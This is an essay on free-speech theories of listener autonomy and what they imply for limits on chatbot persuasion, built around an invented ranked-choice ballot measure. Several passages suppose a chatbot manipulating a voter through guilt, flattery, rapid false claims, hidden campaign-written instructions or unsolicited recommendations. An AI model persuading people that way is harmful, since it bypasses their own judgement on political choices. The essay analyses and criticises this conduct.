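# Limits on AI persuasion derived from theories of listener autonomy in free speech

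## Free speech from the listener's side, and why chatbots raise the question

Listener autonomy is a person's authority to decide what to believe and do by weighing reasons for themselves. Some arguments for free speech rest on it. On this view, a government that suppresses a pamphlet because readers might find it convincing takes over a decision that belongs to the readers. These arguments developed around government censorship. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people have also been asking political questions of chatbots, which are programs that converse using a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text). A chatbot can try to change people's minds as well as inform them. If people have the authority to make up their own minds, there may be some methods of persuasion that a chatbot should avoid, whichever side it argues for.

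### Speakers, listeners and citizens

Most philosophical defences of free speech appeal to the interests of speakers, listeners or citizens in a democracy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* sorts the main theories this way. Speaker theories start from people's interest in saying what they think about justice, religion or how to live, and in working out their views by talking to others. A state that allowed people to express Christian views but not Muslim or Jewish ones would wrong those it silenced, because it would give less weight to their interest in speaking than to their neighbours'.

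Listener theories defend free speech by appealing to the interests of the people who hear or read it. If a state banned Karl Marx's *Capital* today, it would be odd to call Marx, who died in 1883, the main victim, even if the dead can be wronged. The people with the serious complaint would be the living adults who might have read the book and judged it for themselves. The best-known modern statements of this idea come from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and the legal scholar David Strauss. Some of its defenders stress the insult of being treated like a child, while others stress that people choose and pursue their goals better after hearing a wide range of views. Joseph Raz, another philosopher, illustrated the importance of the listener's interest by proposing that if we had to choose between giving our own view on some question and hearing everyone else's, we would choose to hear.

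Democracy theories tie free speech to self-government. If a government outlawed criticism of a proposed tax in the weeks before a referendum on it, the result would lack legitimacy even if officials counted every ballot honestly, because citizens never had the debate that the vote was meant to conclude. Some theorists go further and hold that open political discussion is part of democracy itself, so suspending that discussion partly suspends democracy.

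Ordinary censorship tends to harm all three sets of interests at once, so there is no need to choose between the theories. Seana Shiffrin's theory starts from people as thinkers and unites these interests, since people work out what they think largely by speaking and listening. The theories can give different results, though, when one of the parties is missing. *Capital*, for example, has no living author to object to its censorship. A chatbot's answer may be a similar case. The philosopher Étienne Brown writes in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that, on a popular view in philosophy, language models are not conscious, cannot reflectively endorse what they produce and have no interests for a right of free speech to protect. Brown acknowledges that the point about consciousness is uncertain. If the view is right, speaker theories give the chatbot no claim of its own, though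 its developer may have one, and the person reading the answer still has every claim that a listener has.

Those claims could be made against the state or against the chatbot. A reader might complain that the state has cut off a chatbot's answers, much as it might ban a book, or that the chatbot itself tampered with their judgement. Only the first complaint concerns censorship, so it takes further argument to show that a theory designed to restrain censors supports the second.

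### Moral rights and legal rights

"Free speech" refers to both a moral idea and a body of law, and the two can differ. Some countries' speech laws don't protect blasphemy, so prosecuting a blasphemer there violates no legal right, though one may well think it violates a moral one. The First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects speech from government, covers much speech that expresses racial or religious hatred. A person can accept that this is American law and still dispute whether it should be.

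The law sometimes deliberately protects speech that is morally wrong. People may have a moral duty to avoid certain kinds of harmful speech, but it may be too dangerous to let officials enforce that duty, since they could use the power against their critics. The law would then be right to protect the speech. For the same reason, a chatbot could treat a listener badly even when its output is legal.

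The law recognises listeners to some extent. Brown reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The US government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom a university had invited to speak. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the refusal affected the First Amendment rights of the people who wanted to hear him, but let it stand. Sunstein infers that a restriction on what a chatbot may produce needs an adequate justification if people want to read the output, even if the chatbot has no rights.

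### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Chatbots now measurably shift political attitudes, and many people consult them about politics. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals with one of six popular models. Their views moved significantly compared with those of a control group who chatted about travel, and 44% of those who discussed US political issues reported that the conversation had changed their views. Chatbots instructed to persuade can do more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found them more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults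 from October 12 to 18, 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Eight percent were using chatbots for information about those elections. Roughly half of adults use chatbots at all, so this is a small share of users, but it comes to around twenty million people.

The local news site Fingerlakes1.com reported more of the survey's results in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Among people who used chatbots for election information, 76% had looked for candidates' positions, 71% had checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% (about 3% of all adults) had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. These breakdowns are based on 427 respondents, with a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 percentage points. Eleven percent of adults under 50 used chatbots this way, compared with 4% of those 50 and over.

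Broader questions produce higher figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so a large minority do so at least occasionally. An earlier survey by Pew Research Center (2026) found 13% of adults getting news from chatbots, and AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) put the share at 11%, up from 6% in 2024. But 63% of Verasight's respondents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for in the midterms.

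### A voter and a ballot measure

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he brought up his guiding principles, the chatbot replied that it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views or tell him how to vote, but that it could help him investigate candidates by criteria he chose. But McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. Several voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for races low on the ballot, where news coverage is thin. Voters in those races have few other sources to check a chatbot's answers against.

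In an invented example, a city is voting on whether to adopt ranked-choice voting for its council elections. Currently, the candidate with the most votes wins, even with well under half of them. Under the measure, voters would rank the candidates. If nobody had a majority of first choices, officials would eliminate the last-placed candidate, transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice, and repeat until somebody had a majority. The local paper has run one article about the measure. A voter asks a general-purpose chatbot what it would do and what people say for and against it.

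In the simplest version, no campaign has influenced the chatbot's instructions, and the voter has told it nothing personal. The chatbot's answer contains only an accurate explanation of the count and each side's argument. Supporters argue that the winner would need wider support than is now required when candidates split the vote. Opponents argue that the ballot takes more effort to fill in and the count is harder to follow.

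That answer seems unobjectionable, even if a thousand voters read it and changed their minds. Hewitt and colleagues give some support to the idea that a shift in opinion need not be a sign of unfair persuasion. Their topics included ranked-choice voting, and across all the proposals, the average shifts after talking to a chatbot tended to resemble those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens study balanced materials and debate an issue with one another before answering again. As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, the resemblance does not show that the chatbots changed opinions by the same means, and the means are what a listener would have grounds to object to. A means-based limit fits that objection because it restricts how a system persuades, whatever view it argues for and however many people it convinces.

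Changing one feature of the voter's conversation can make it contentious. A campaign might have written the chatbot's instructions without the voter knowing. The answer might contain forty claims in quick succession, a few of them false. It might play on the voter's fears, flatter the voter, or draw on what the voter had told the chatbot about themselves the week before. The chatbot might volunteer a recommendation, and it might give the same one to every voter in the city.

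### Persuasion and manipulation, provisionally

Persuasion, in a broad sense, is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, without force or threats. Rational persuasion gives the person reasons and evidence they can assess. Manipulation bypasses or impairs that assessment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists everyday tactics that people commonly call manipulative. In its example, Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He might now exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty for preferring something else, warn her that her friends will disapprove, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Each tactic has a counterpart in the ballot-measure case. For example, a chatbot could tell the voter that a decent neighbour would vote yes, or that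 voting systems are too confusing for most people and the voter should follow its recommendation.

The border of manipulation is blurry, even under the definitions above. Making someone feel guilty may be fair if they really are about to do something seriously wrong. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate gives the same information as one who mentions a 10% fatality rate, yet some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often after hearing the first. A chatbot that summarises a ballot measure also has to put one argument before the other. Anyone who counts every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion as manipulation, and thinks manipulation is always wrong, has to condemn all influence except reasoned argument and evidence. Few people would accept that, so the entry separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and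 why manipulation is wrong.

### The system, the developer and the state

Suppose the chatbot tells the voter that a decent neighbour would vote yes, and suppose this counts as manipulation. This raises three questions that people often confuse with one another.

One question is what the system should refrain from doing. "Should" here sets a standard for the chatbot's conduct, which its makers can aim at and others can check. We can set this standard without assuming that a chatbot has duties or a conscience, just as we can say a kitchen scale should be accurate without blaming it for a wrong reading.

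Another question is what the developer, a company made up of people who can have duties, owes its users. The answer doesn't simply follow from what the system did. A careful developer may have tested for guilt-tripping, removed nearly all of it and still missed this instance. A developer that checked nothing has arguably treated its users worse, even if, by luck, its chatbot has yet to send anyone a manipulative sentence.

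The last question is what the state may require, and on pain of what penalty. Listeners' interests provide reasons both for and against regulation. Brown cites the legal scholars Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, who argue that a law against AI output on topics such as abortion or climate change would keep users from arguments they might find persuasive, even if its wording seemed neutral between viewpoints. Brown also explains how a citizen's right to information could support a legal duty on chatbots to present contrasting answers to controversial questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly separates the question of whether social media companies have moral duties to restrict harmful speech from the question of whether the law should enforce those duties.

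Skipping these steps leads to two bad arguments: that the law should forbid chatbots to manipulate voters merely because manipulation is wrong, and that a chatbot may persuade by any means merely because the government may not interfere. Someone could consistently hold that the chatbot should not exploit the voter's guilt, and that its developer should test for this before every election, and still not want a city attorney deciding in October which of its sentences about the measure went too far.

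## Why listeners' autonomy supports free speech

The classic case against letting officials police persuasion is Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), which argues that a government may not silence some people to stop others from believing them. Scanlon later abandoned much of this argument, but writers on listener autonomy still build on it or explain where it went wrong.

### Scanlon's argument

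Governments may normally stop people from harming one another, and speech can do harm, for example by ruining reputations or persuading people to commit crimes. Defenders of free speech therefore have to explain why a government should tolerate harms from speech that it wouldn't tolerate from anything else. John Stuart Mill's answer, in *On Liberty* (1859), was largely that open discussion helps people find the truth and understand why it is true. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* identify two weaknesses in that answer. It relies on a prediction about how censorship will affect what people know, which could be wrong, for instance when a harmful claim is already known to be false. It also gives speech no absolute protection, because something else might matter more than true belief in a given case.

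Scanlon tried to defend free speech without relying on a prediction, by starting from what makes a government legitimate. On his account, a government is legitimate only if citizens can recognise its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. People who regard themselves as autonomous must see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for and against doing things. They could not consistently do that and also let the government keep an argument from them because it might convince them, so a legitimate government can't have that power.

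Sovereignty in this sense is undemanding. Citizens can be sovereign even though they make mistakes and never have all the information they would like. They can take an expert's word for something, as long as they have their own reasons to think the expert is probably right. They remain sovereign even if they obey a law only because they fear prison, since the threat changes what it is sensible to do but leaves them free to think the law is bad.

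Autonomous listeners can't hand over control of the evidence. Suppose a city council bans a leaflet claiming that ranked-choice voting would lead officials to discard thousands of valid ballots. The council thinks the claim is false, and it may be right. A voter reads everything still in circulation, finds no serious objection to ranked-choice voting and decides to support it. But the voter can no longer count the lack of serious objections in its favour, because the council has been removing the ones it feared people would believe.

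Scanlon derived what he called the Millian Principle from this reasoning. Under this principle, a government may not justify a legal restriction on speech by citing either of two kinds of harm, even when the harm would not have happened without the speech. The first is the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs. The second is the harm people cause when speech persuades them that a harmful act is worth performing. If an essay convinces its readers to stop paying a tax, the government can pursue the readers for the money, but it can't ban the essay for convincing them. Autonomous citizens have to judge for themselves whether they should obey a law, so they need to hear the case against obeying it.

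The principle limits the government's reasons for restricting speech, so it does not make any particular act of speech immune from restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with protesters who burned their draft cards during the Vietnam War. A government that banned the burning to limit the views people encountered would be making a decision that belongs to listeners. A general ban on fires in public places would probably not raise this concern, even though it would stop the same protest.

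Scanlon also did not think he had shown that people have a right to all the information they need. In *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (2026), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes Scanlon's remark that it would be "a long step" from the limit on governments to such a right. A city violates the Millian Principle if it bans the leaflet, but not if it fails to explain its own ballot measure, even though that failure may leave voters less informed than the ban would.

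### Giving reasons and giving means

Scanlon distinguished two ways in which speech can contribute to a harmful act. It can point out what the listener takes to be good reasons for the act, or it can contribute in some other way, such as by supplying the means to do what the listener already wanted to do. The Millian Principle protects only the first kind of speech, so Scanlon thought the government could stop someone from publishing a recipe for making nerve gas at home.

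The distinction depends on who is responsible for an act that follows from speech. Suppose an essayist argues that robbing banks is a justified form of protest, and a reader considers the argument, agrees and robs one. The essay led to the robbery only through the reader's own judgement. Someone who gives a robber the combination to the safe also contributes through words, but those words help carry out a plan the robber already had and didn't need to be persuaded to adopt.

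The MIT OpenCourseWare notes question the distinction between giving people reasons to act and giving them the means. Telling a would-be robber that one bank has lax security does both. It's also doubtful that people ordinarily consider someone who recommended the robbery less responsible than the getaway driver. The notes suggest that the better distinction may be between showing people the reasons they have and changing those reasons. A neighbour who explains why ranked-choice voting would be fairer shows you a reason you already have. If she instead threatens to publish embarrassing photographs unless you vote for it, she gives you a strong new reason but doesn't respect your judgement.

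Wherever one draws the line, the essayist escapes blame because the reader assessed the essay. Speech that gets its result without any such assessment lacks this ground for protection. Shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre is an example. Scanlon accepted that the law could forbid it, even though the people in the crowd run because they have come to believe that running is worth it. A plausible reason is that they have no time to consider whether it is. Mill similarly thought newspapers should be free to call corn dealers starvers of the poor, but that the law could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Assessment can fail in other ways too, and telling when it has failed is a hard problem that needs separate treatment.

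Scanlon also allowed an exception for situations close to catastrophe. Cohen-Almagor (2019), in *Racism and hate speech*, complains that Scanlon never adequately explained what would qualify. The complaint is fair, and it is a problem for an argument whose appeal was that nobody would have to weigh speech against its consequences.

### Strauss on persuasion and lying

Strauss (1991), in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, defended a narrower rule, the persuasion principle, under which the government may not suppress speech on the ground that it is likely to persuade people to do something harmful. He thought that American courts had long followed something like this rule. The principle overlaps with the part of the Millian Principle that deals with harmful acts. But Strauss understood persuasion to involve some appeal to the listener's reason, so his principle does not give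 lies the same protection as arguments.

The persuasion principle would protect speech that calls for something terrible even when replies come too late or convince no one. It therefore can't rest only on the common defence that the government need not step in because others can answer a bad argument with a better one.

Strauss relied on autonomy instead, comparing lying with coercion. Someone who coerces you makes you serve their purposes instead of your own, and a liar can do the same without a threat. If a dealer says that a car with a cracked engine runs perfectly, the buyer may reason flawlessly from that claim and still carry out the dealer's plan. On Strauss's view, a government that suppresses an argument to keep people from acting on it interferes with their reasoning in a similar way. It controls what they have to reason with so that they reach the conclusions officials want. Wells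 (1997), in *Reinvigorating Autonomy*, quotes his conclusion that violations of the persuasion principle "manipulate people by, in part, taking over their thinking processes".

The comparison is imperfect because the dealer asserts something false, whereas a censor may only leave something out, as everyone who speaks does. A dealer who doesn't mention the cheaper car across the street hasn't taken control of the buyer's thinking. Censorship is presumably different because the buyer can still visit the other dealership, while a ban keeps listeners from hearing the argument elsewhere. If so, the seriousness of an omission depends partly on how easily the listener could hear the missing argument from someone else.

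Strauss's comparison of censorship to lying gives listeners a complaint against liars. If censorship is wrong because it resembles lying, then lying must also be wrong, and for a reason that concerns the victim's control over their own thinking. Scanlon's 1972 principle gave deceived listeners no such complaint. It only barred governments from citing the listener's false belief as a reason to restrict the lie. Strauss's view is closer to the general pattern that *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006) describes, in which autonomy theories tend to support government restrictions on deception, at least when the restrictions are meant to protect the autonomy of people who would otherwise be deceived.

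Strauss allowed an exception to the persuasion principle when following it would have very severe consequences. He thought courts could use the autonomy justification to decide when consequences were severe enough, instead of weighing every act of speech against its harms. This exception is more structured than Scanlon's exception for near catastrophes, but judges would still have to decide where the threshold lies.

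His other qualification is more unusual because it concedes a fault in the principle he was defending. He said the principle has a libertarian bias, since it registers wrongs by the government but systematically underemphasises comparable wrongs by private parties. The council violates the persuasion principle if it suppresses the leaflet, but nobody violates it if the owner of the only local newspaper lies about the measure for a month, even though the voters' reasoning may suffer more. Wells describes how critics of the Supreme Court's free speech decisions, among them Sunstein and the legal scholar Owen Fiss, argued that rich and powerful private speakers can distort public debate as much as any regulation does. Fiss and Sunstein took this as a reason to rely less on autonomy. Wells replies that autonomy, as Immanuel Kant understood it, includes a responsibility to respect one another's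 dignity as well as freedom from the government. Strauss's own concession leaves open what private speakers owe to listeners, but it does suggest that an argument from autonomy should consider private conduct as well as the government's.

### Insult and information

Some philosophers reach similar conclusions about censorship without Scanlon's account of legitimate government. Ronald Dworkin held that a government insults its citizens when it decides they can't be trusted to hear an opinion because it might persuade them. Thomas Nagel also based his argument on respect for each person's reason. As Cohen-Almagor explains, both held that censoring hate speech would be wrong even if its harm to its targets and to society outweighed its benefits.

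The idea of an insult explains why censorship is galling even when the censored book is bad. It works less well for other ways of wronging a listener, such as fraud. A con artist may think highly of the victim's intelligence and avoid honest argument for that reason. Treating people as obstacles still seems disrespectful, whatever one thinks of their intelligence, but it's a different kind of disrespect from assuming that adults can't handle a pamphlet.

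Mill, Raz and the philosopher Joshua Cohen put more weight on what listeners gain. Mill argued that anyone may be wrong, including the censor. An unpopular view may be true or partly true, and even a plainly false one can help people understand why they reject it. He thought heated arguments mainly benefit "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", since committed partisans seldom change their minds. His argument requires only that open debate be a better way of finding the truth than letting an authority announce it and suppress other views. Critics often attribute to him the stronger claim that truth always wins in open debate, which psychology gives us good reason to doubt.

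Raz's thought experiment about choosing between speaking and hearing supports the same conclusion, though he wants to protect a public good, a lively public discussion from which everybody can learn. Cohen distinguishes people's expressive interest in putting their views to others, their deliberative interest in working out what is worth doing and why, and their informational interest in reliable information about how to do it. He weighs these interests against several kinds of harm. Defamation harms someone directly, racist speech can damage the environment in which people live as equals, and a speech in favour of a war does harm only if it persuades people to fight one.

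Cohen thinks this balancing usually doesn't justify restricting speech, even when the harm is serious, because of some fairly ordinary facts about governments and people. Those in power dislike criticism and will use what means they have to avoid it. If the law punishes falsehood, people who are telling the truth will also hesitate to speak, since they can't be sure of proving it. Groups with little power tend to do badly under vague rules that powerful people apply. Together, these facts justify strong protection for speech in many circumstances, without deriving it from any single principle about autonomy.

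Unlike the other theories, information-based theories imply that a listener can be badly off even when no one has censored, insulted or deceived them. In the ballot-measure example, the local paper has run only one article, so the voters' interest in information is poorly served before any campaign or chatbot gets involved, and an accurate summary of both sides helps them. Scanlon's 1972 principle does not apply here, since no government has restricted anything.

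### Shiffrin's thinkers

Shiffrin (2011), in *A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, objects that theories about speakers and theories about listeners start from speech rather than from the thinking that leads people to speak and listen. On her account, free speech protects the free development and operation of a person's mind. This lets her defend speech that fits awkwardly into political theories of free speech. For example, she finds it strained to defend Stravinsky's music on the grounds that it makes listeners more open-minded and therefore better citizens of a democracy. His freedom to compose and the audience's freedom to listen shouldn't depend on how *The Rite of Spring* affects people's politics.

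She lists the interests that thinkers have, including interests in responding well to reasons and facts, believing true things, using their imaginations and becoming distinct individuals. The list also includes an interest in forming beliefs and intentions through processes that are mostly, and over the long term, free of "distortive influences". This interest bears on persuasion more closely than anything in Scanlon or Strauss. In such a process, outside forces don't determine all or most of how a person's thinking develops, unless those forces are the reasons and facts that the person is responding to.

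Not every outside influence is a problem on this view. If a friend points out a flaw in the measure and you change your mind, the friend caused the change, but you were responding to the flaw. An influence becomes a problem when the way it causes a belief is unrelated to any reason for holding it. Because Shiffrin is describing what happens for the most part and over the long term, a single lapse need not undermine a person's thinking, but a steady influence could, even if each instance were small.

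In *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011), Scanlon welcomes the breadth of Shiffrin's theory but doubts that it is as unified as it looks. Many of the interests she lists concern self-development, but people also want true beliefs for more ordinary purposes, such as getting a particular candidate elected. He finds a theory that traces everything back to the growth of the mind "unhelpfully monistic and high-minded".

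Scanlon also suspects that Shiffrin has really given a theory of freedom of thought. The objection to government interference with people's minds is the same whether the subject is tax policy or music. Limits on speech, by contrast, have to take account of how much each kind of speech matters and how likely officials are to abuse a power over it. Scanlon says that a policy of spreading confusion and disinformation would be clearly objectionable, but he questions whether it is best described as a violation of freedom of speech. The same doubt applies to much of what a manipulative speaker does. The speaker may seriously wrong the listener without infringing anyone's freedom of speech, even if free speech theory helps to explain the wrong.

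### Scanlon changes his mind

By the end of the 1970s Scanlon had concluded that his Millian Principle was too strong. If a government may never restrict speech because it causes false beliefs, it is hard to see how it can ban deceptive advertising. He returned to the subject in *Freedom of expression and categories of expression* (1979), which treats free speech as an example of a wider puzzle about what justifies the limits that rights place on actions, even those done for good reasons. His earlier theory justified these limits, but it required people to accept any amount of harm so long as it came about through belief, and Scanlon no longer saw why they should.

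His replacement begins with the interests of everyone speech affects. Participants want ways to reach others with their views. Audiences want access to information and opinion, and good conditions for forming their own beliefs. Bystanders have to live with the results, which can include a healthier political life as well as noise and litter. A right to free expression consists of the limits on government power that protect these interests without burdening others too much. Whether the right includes a particular limit therefore depends partly on what governments actually do when they have a given power.

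In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) distinguishes advertising from politics. A law against false advertising may well serve the audience, and it doesn't seem to threaten anyone's ability to make up their mind. The tests of whether a claim about a product is true are fairly clear, and governments are less partisan about competing brands than about competing parties. In politics, citizens have an important interest in deciding for themselves, and a government with the power to suppress false political opinions would plainly endanger that interest. Scanlon therefore still holds that a government can't restrict political speech on the ground that it will lead people to false beliefs, but he doesn't think this follows from the idea of autonomy.

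Cohen-Almagor retells a story that helps explain how much distrust of government contributes to this conclusion. As a boy in the early 1950s, Scanlon complained to his father about a slanted newspaper article and asked how anyone could be allowed to print such things. His father asked who would decide what could be printed. Scanlon says he has been thinking about that question ever since.

The change in Scanlon's reasons matters even where his conclusion stays the same. In 1972, he held listeners responsible for their own beliefs, so he did not count the harm of being misled when weighing whether to restrict speech. In his later theory, he does count it. A voter who believes a lie about a ballot measure has lost something important, though the law may still have to leave the liar alone because restricting such speech is too dangerous. The later theory therefore leaves much more room to criticise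 speech that the government should not restrict.

### Which autonomy?

Scanlon also objected to the word itself. His 2011 article includes a passage, which he calls a rant, headed "Can we please stop talking about autonomy?" People use "autonomy" to mean a capacity that free speech improves, a liberty that others shouldn't interfere with, or responsibility for one's own opinions. All three matter, but they are different, and an argument that switches between them is invalid. Cohen had a similar worry. Godfrey-Smith quotes him as saying that autonomy has "a capaciousness that strikes me as a vice" in a theory of free expression.

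The philosopher Susan Brison made this point most forcefully in *The Autonomy Defense of Free Speech* (1998). She argued that no single sense of autonomy supports all the conclusions that defenders of free speech want to draw from it. She also asked why they suppose that autonomy forbids interference with speech but not with other activities. Governments make people wear seat belts and stop them from buying certain drugs, and few free speech theorists regard these laws as serious violations of autonomy.

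Whether autonomy supports free speech depends on what autonomy requires. If it is compatible with coercion, as Scanlon first held, it is not obvious why losing access to a few pamphlets would destroy it. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes observe that people always make decisions with incomplete information and seem to do so autonomously. If autonomy instead requires favourable conditions for thought, banning a pamphlet can certainly damage it, but so can speech. Hate speech may intimidate its targets, and propaganda may confuse its audience, so autonomy in this stronger sense will sometimes be an argument for restricting speech.

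In 1994 the legal scholar Richard Fallon named two senses of autonomy. Ascriptive autonomy is a right to decide for oneself, which people have whether or not they reason well. Descriptive autonomy is an actual condition, and people have more of it when they are informed, able to reason and free of manipulation. Scanlon's sovereign citizen of 1972 has ascriptive autonomy. Cohen-Almagor objects that people are not autonomous to the extent that they are coerced, which concerns something closer to descriptive autonomy. He and Scanlon therefore disagree less than they appear to.

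Descriptive and ascriptive autonomy can conflict. A law against false claims about ballot measures might leave voters better informed, which would increase their descriptive autonomy. But it would also let officials decide which claims voters get to consider, which ascriptive autonomy forbids. Likewise, someone who hides a misleading leaflet from a gullible friend may improve the friend's beliefs, but doesn't treat the choice of what to read as the friend's own. Neither kind of autonomy can replace the other, because ascriptive autonomy explains why gullible people have as much right to hear arguments as anyone else, and descriptive autonomy explains what they lose when a skilful liar deceives them.

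### Godfrey-Smith's return to 1972

Godfrey-Smith thinks Scanlon gave up too much. He keeps the idea that making up one's mind has a special status but drops most of the Kantian theory of agency around it. He treats autonomy as a negative freedom, meaning that other people don't interfere with how you form your beliefs. Speech deserves protection because people form beliefs largely by talking and listening. He also drops Scanlon's restriction to coercion by the state, so the argument can apply to university rules or social norms.

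He fits this into an account of tolerance that he developed with Ben Kerr. The base level consists of people's non-interfering choices, including speech that leaves the listener free to choose. Interference means coercion or constraint, such as threatening a speaker or getting them into trouble with the law. Politely telling someone that they are making a mistake doesn't count. First-level tolerance means leaving base-level speech alone. The next level concerns whether to tolerate people who do interfere. A society can let everyone speak and also stop hecklers from drowning out a lecture without paradox, because the hecklers are preventing an audience from hearing something, while the lecturer isn't preventing anyone from doing anything.

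Godfrey-Smith makes exceptions for advertising and defamation, and he accepts that trials and elections may need special rules. The hardest case for him is deliberate falsehood in politics. He opposes government action against it because insincerity is hard to detect and the people who would judge it often have an interest in the result. When a friend asked whether he would still object if insincerity could be detected reliably, he conceded that perhaps he would not. Dishonesty undermines the trust that makes discussion worth protecting, and if it is acceptable to restrain people who interfere with discussion, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to restrain people who undermine it.

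He makes no such concession about honest error. In his view, everyone, including the authorities, is "groping forward" on difficult questions, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat some wrong opinions as a disease. He distinguishes lying from being wrong more sharply than Scanlon did in 1972, when Scanlon held that false beliefs could not justify restricting speech, however they came about.

It's less clear that Godfrey-Smith's lighter theory can withstand criticism. Once he gives up the Kantian foundation, the link between free discussion and independent belief is only causal. It generally holds but could fail in some settings, so a critic can ask why it shouldn't be weighed against other considerations. Godfrey-Smith admits that he has no decisive answer. He resists case-by-case balancing partly from philosophical temperament and partly because he doesn't trust the people who would do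 it. This position brings him fairly close to the later Scanlon, at least about politics.

### What would wrong the voter

The theories agree about a great deal of censorship but differ on the case of the voter asking about ranked-choice voting. We can set aside for now whether a company or its chatbot owes listeners the same things as a government, and consider only what the voter could complain of.

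Suppose the voter hears an accurate argument for the measure, finds it convincing and votes yes, and the measure later turns out badly. None of these theories gives the voter grounds to complain about having heard the argument. The bad result doesn't show that anyone interfered with the voter's judgement, and neither would learning that the same argument had convinced half the city.

Now suppose that someone keeps the opponents' best argument from the voter for fear that it will be persuasive. If the city does this by law, Scanlon's original theory condemns it as an illegitimate use of power, and Strauss would compare it to a lie. Dworkin would call it an insult. For Raz or Cohen, the harm is that the voter misses the argument, so it matters a good deal whether the voter could easily have found it elsewhere. This matters much less to Dworkin, because assuming that the voter can't cope with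 the argument is just as insulting when the suppression fails.

The theories also differ over false statements. Suppose the voter hears that the city's machines can't count ranked ballots, when they can. If the speaker is lying, Strauss would say the speaker wrongs the voter by taking over part of the voter's reasoning, and Godfrey-Smith would add the damage to trust. If the speaker has made an honest mistake, neither explanation applies. But the voter is just as misinformed, and a theory based on the listener's interest in information has to count that as the same loss. Scanlon's 1972 theory bars the government from citing the false belief to justify restricting the speech in either case, and it doesn't address whether the liar has behaved badly.

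Finally, the voter may hear nothing false but be made to feel that no decent neighbour could vote no. The voter's information is intact, and there may be no lie for Strauss to object to, although his worry about taking over someone's thinking could extend to this kind of pressure. Shiffrin's theory fits the case best. If the guilt has no connection with the merits of the measure, the voter holds a belief that someone else chose for them. One such sentence would hardly count as distorting the voter's mind in the main and over the long term. A voter who got most of their political opinions this way, over several years and from the same source, would have a much stronger complaint, even if every opinion were correct.

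## From a limit on governments to a limit on AI systems

Scanlon and Strauss were writing about governments. A company that runs a chatbot can't ban a leaflet, and a chatbot that makes a voter feel guilty hasn't censored anybody. Applying their theories to AI systems takes a further argument, which has four premises:

1. Free speech protects listeners' authority to assess reasons for themselves.
2. Private speakers can violate that authority too.
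3. An AI system has no expressive interest of its own that outweighs the listener's claim.
4. A developer can restrain its system without silencing any person.

The conclusion is that developers should have their systems refrain from influence that gets around the listener's assessment.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the voter can fairly complain about a manipulative chatbot. But people often tolerate behaviour they could fairly complain about. A canvasser who plays on your guilt wrongs you a little, and we tolerate a lot of this because canvassers have their own stake in speaking and policing their tone would stop some of them from speaking. If premises 3 and 4 are true, these reasons for tolerance mostly disappear when the speaker is a chatbot. The conclusion is about what developers ought to do, not what the law should require.

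### The right to receive information

The closest thing to premise 1 in American law is a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the post office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted to receive his copy of the *Peking Review* without having to request it. As the legal scholar Eugene Volokh remarks in the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech*, many people at the time would not have wanted to be on a list of those who had requested communist propaganda. The Court struck the law down because it interfered with the rights of American readers, and left open whether foreign senders had any rights. A reader can therefore have a claim even if the speaker has none, and this may be true of anyone reading a chatbot's answer.

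*Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976) concerned a ban on pharmacists advertising prescription drug prices. The pharmacists' motive was commercial, but the Court focused on the customers, who might care more about drug prices than about the most urgent political debate of the day. In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago (2026) relies on these two cases to argue that courts should ask what a chatbot's user is entitled to read before asking whether the chatbot is a speaker.

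*Kleindienst v. Mandel* is less helpful to listeners, because the Court upheld the government's refusal of a visa to the Belgian Marxist without weighing their rights against the government's reason. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a think-tank paper arguing that the First Amendment protects AI output, leaves *Mandel* off its list of favourable precedents and calls it "a wash". Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly includes the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". Brown reports that the legal scholar Marco Bassini sees no apparent reason to exclude AI-generated content from it.

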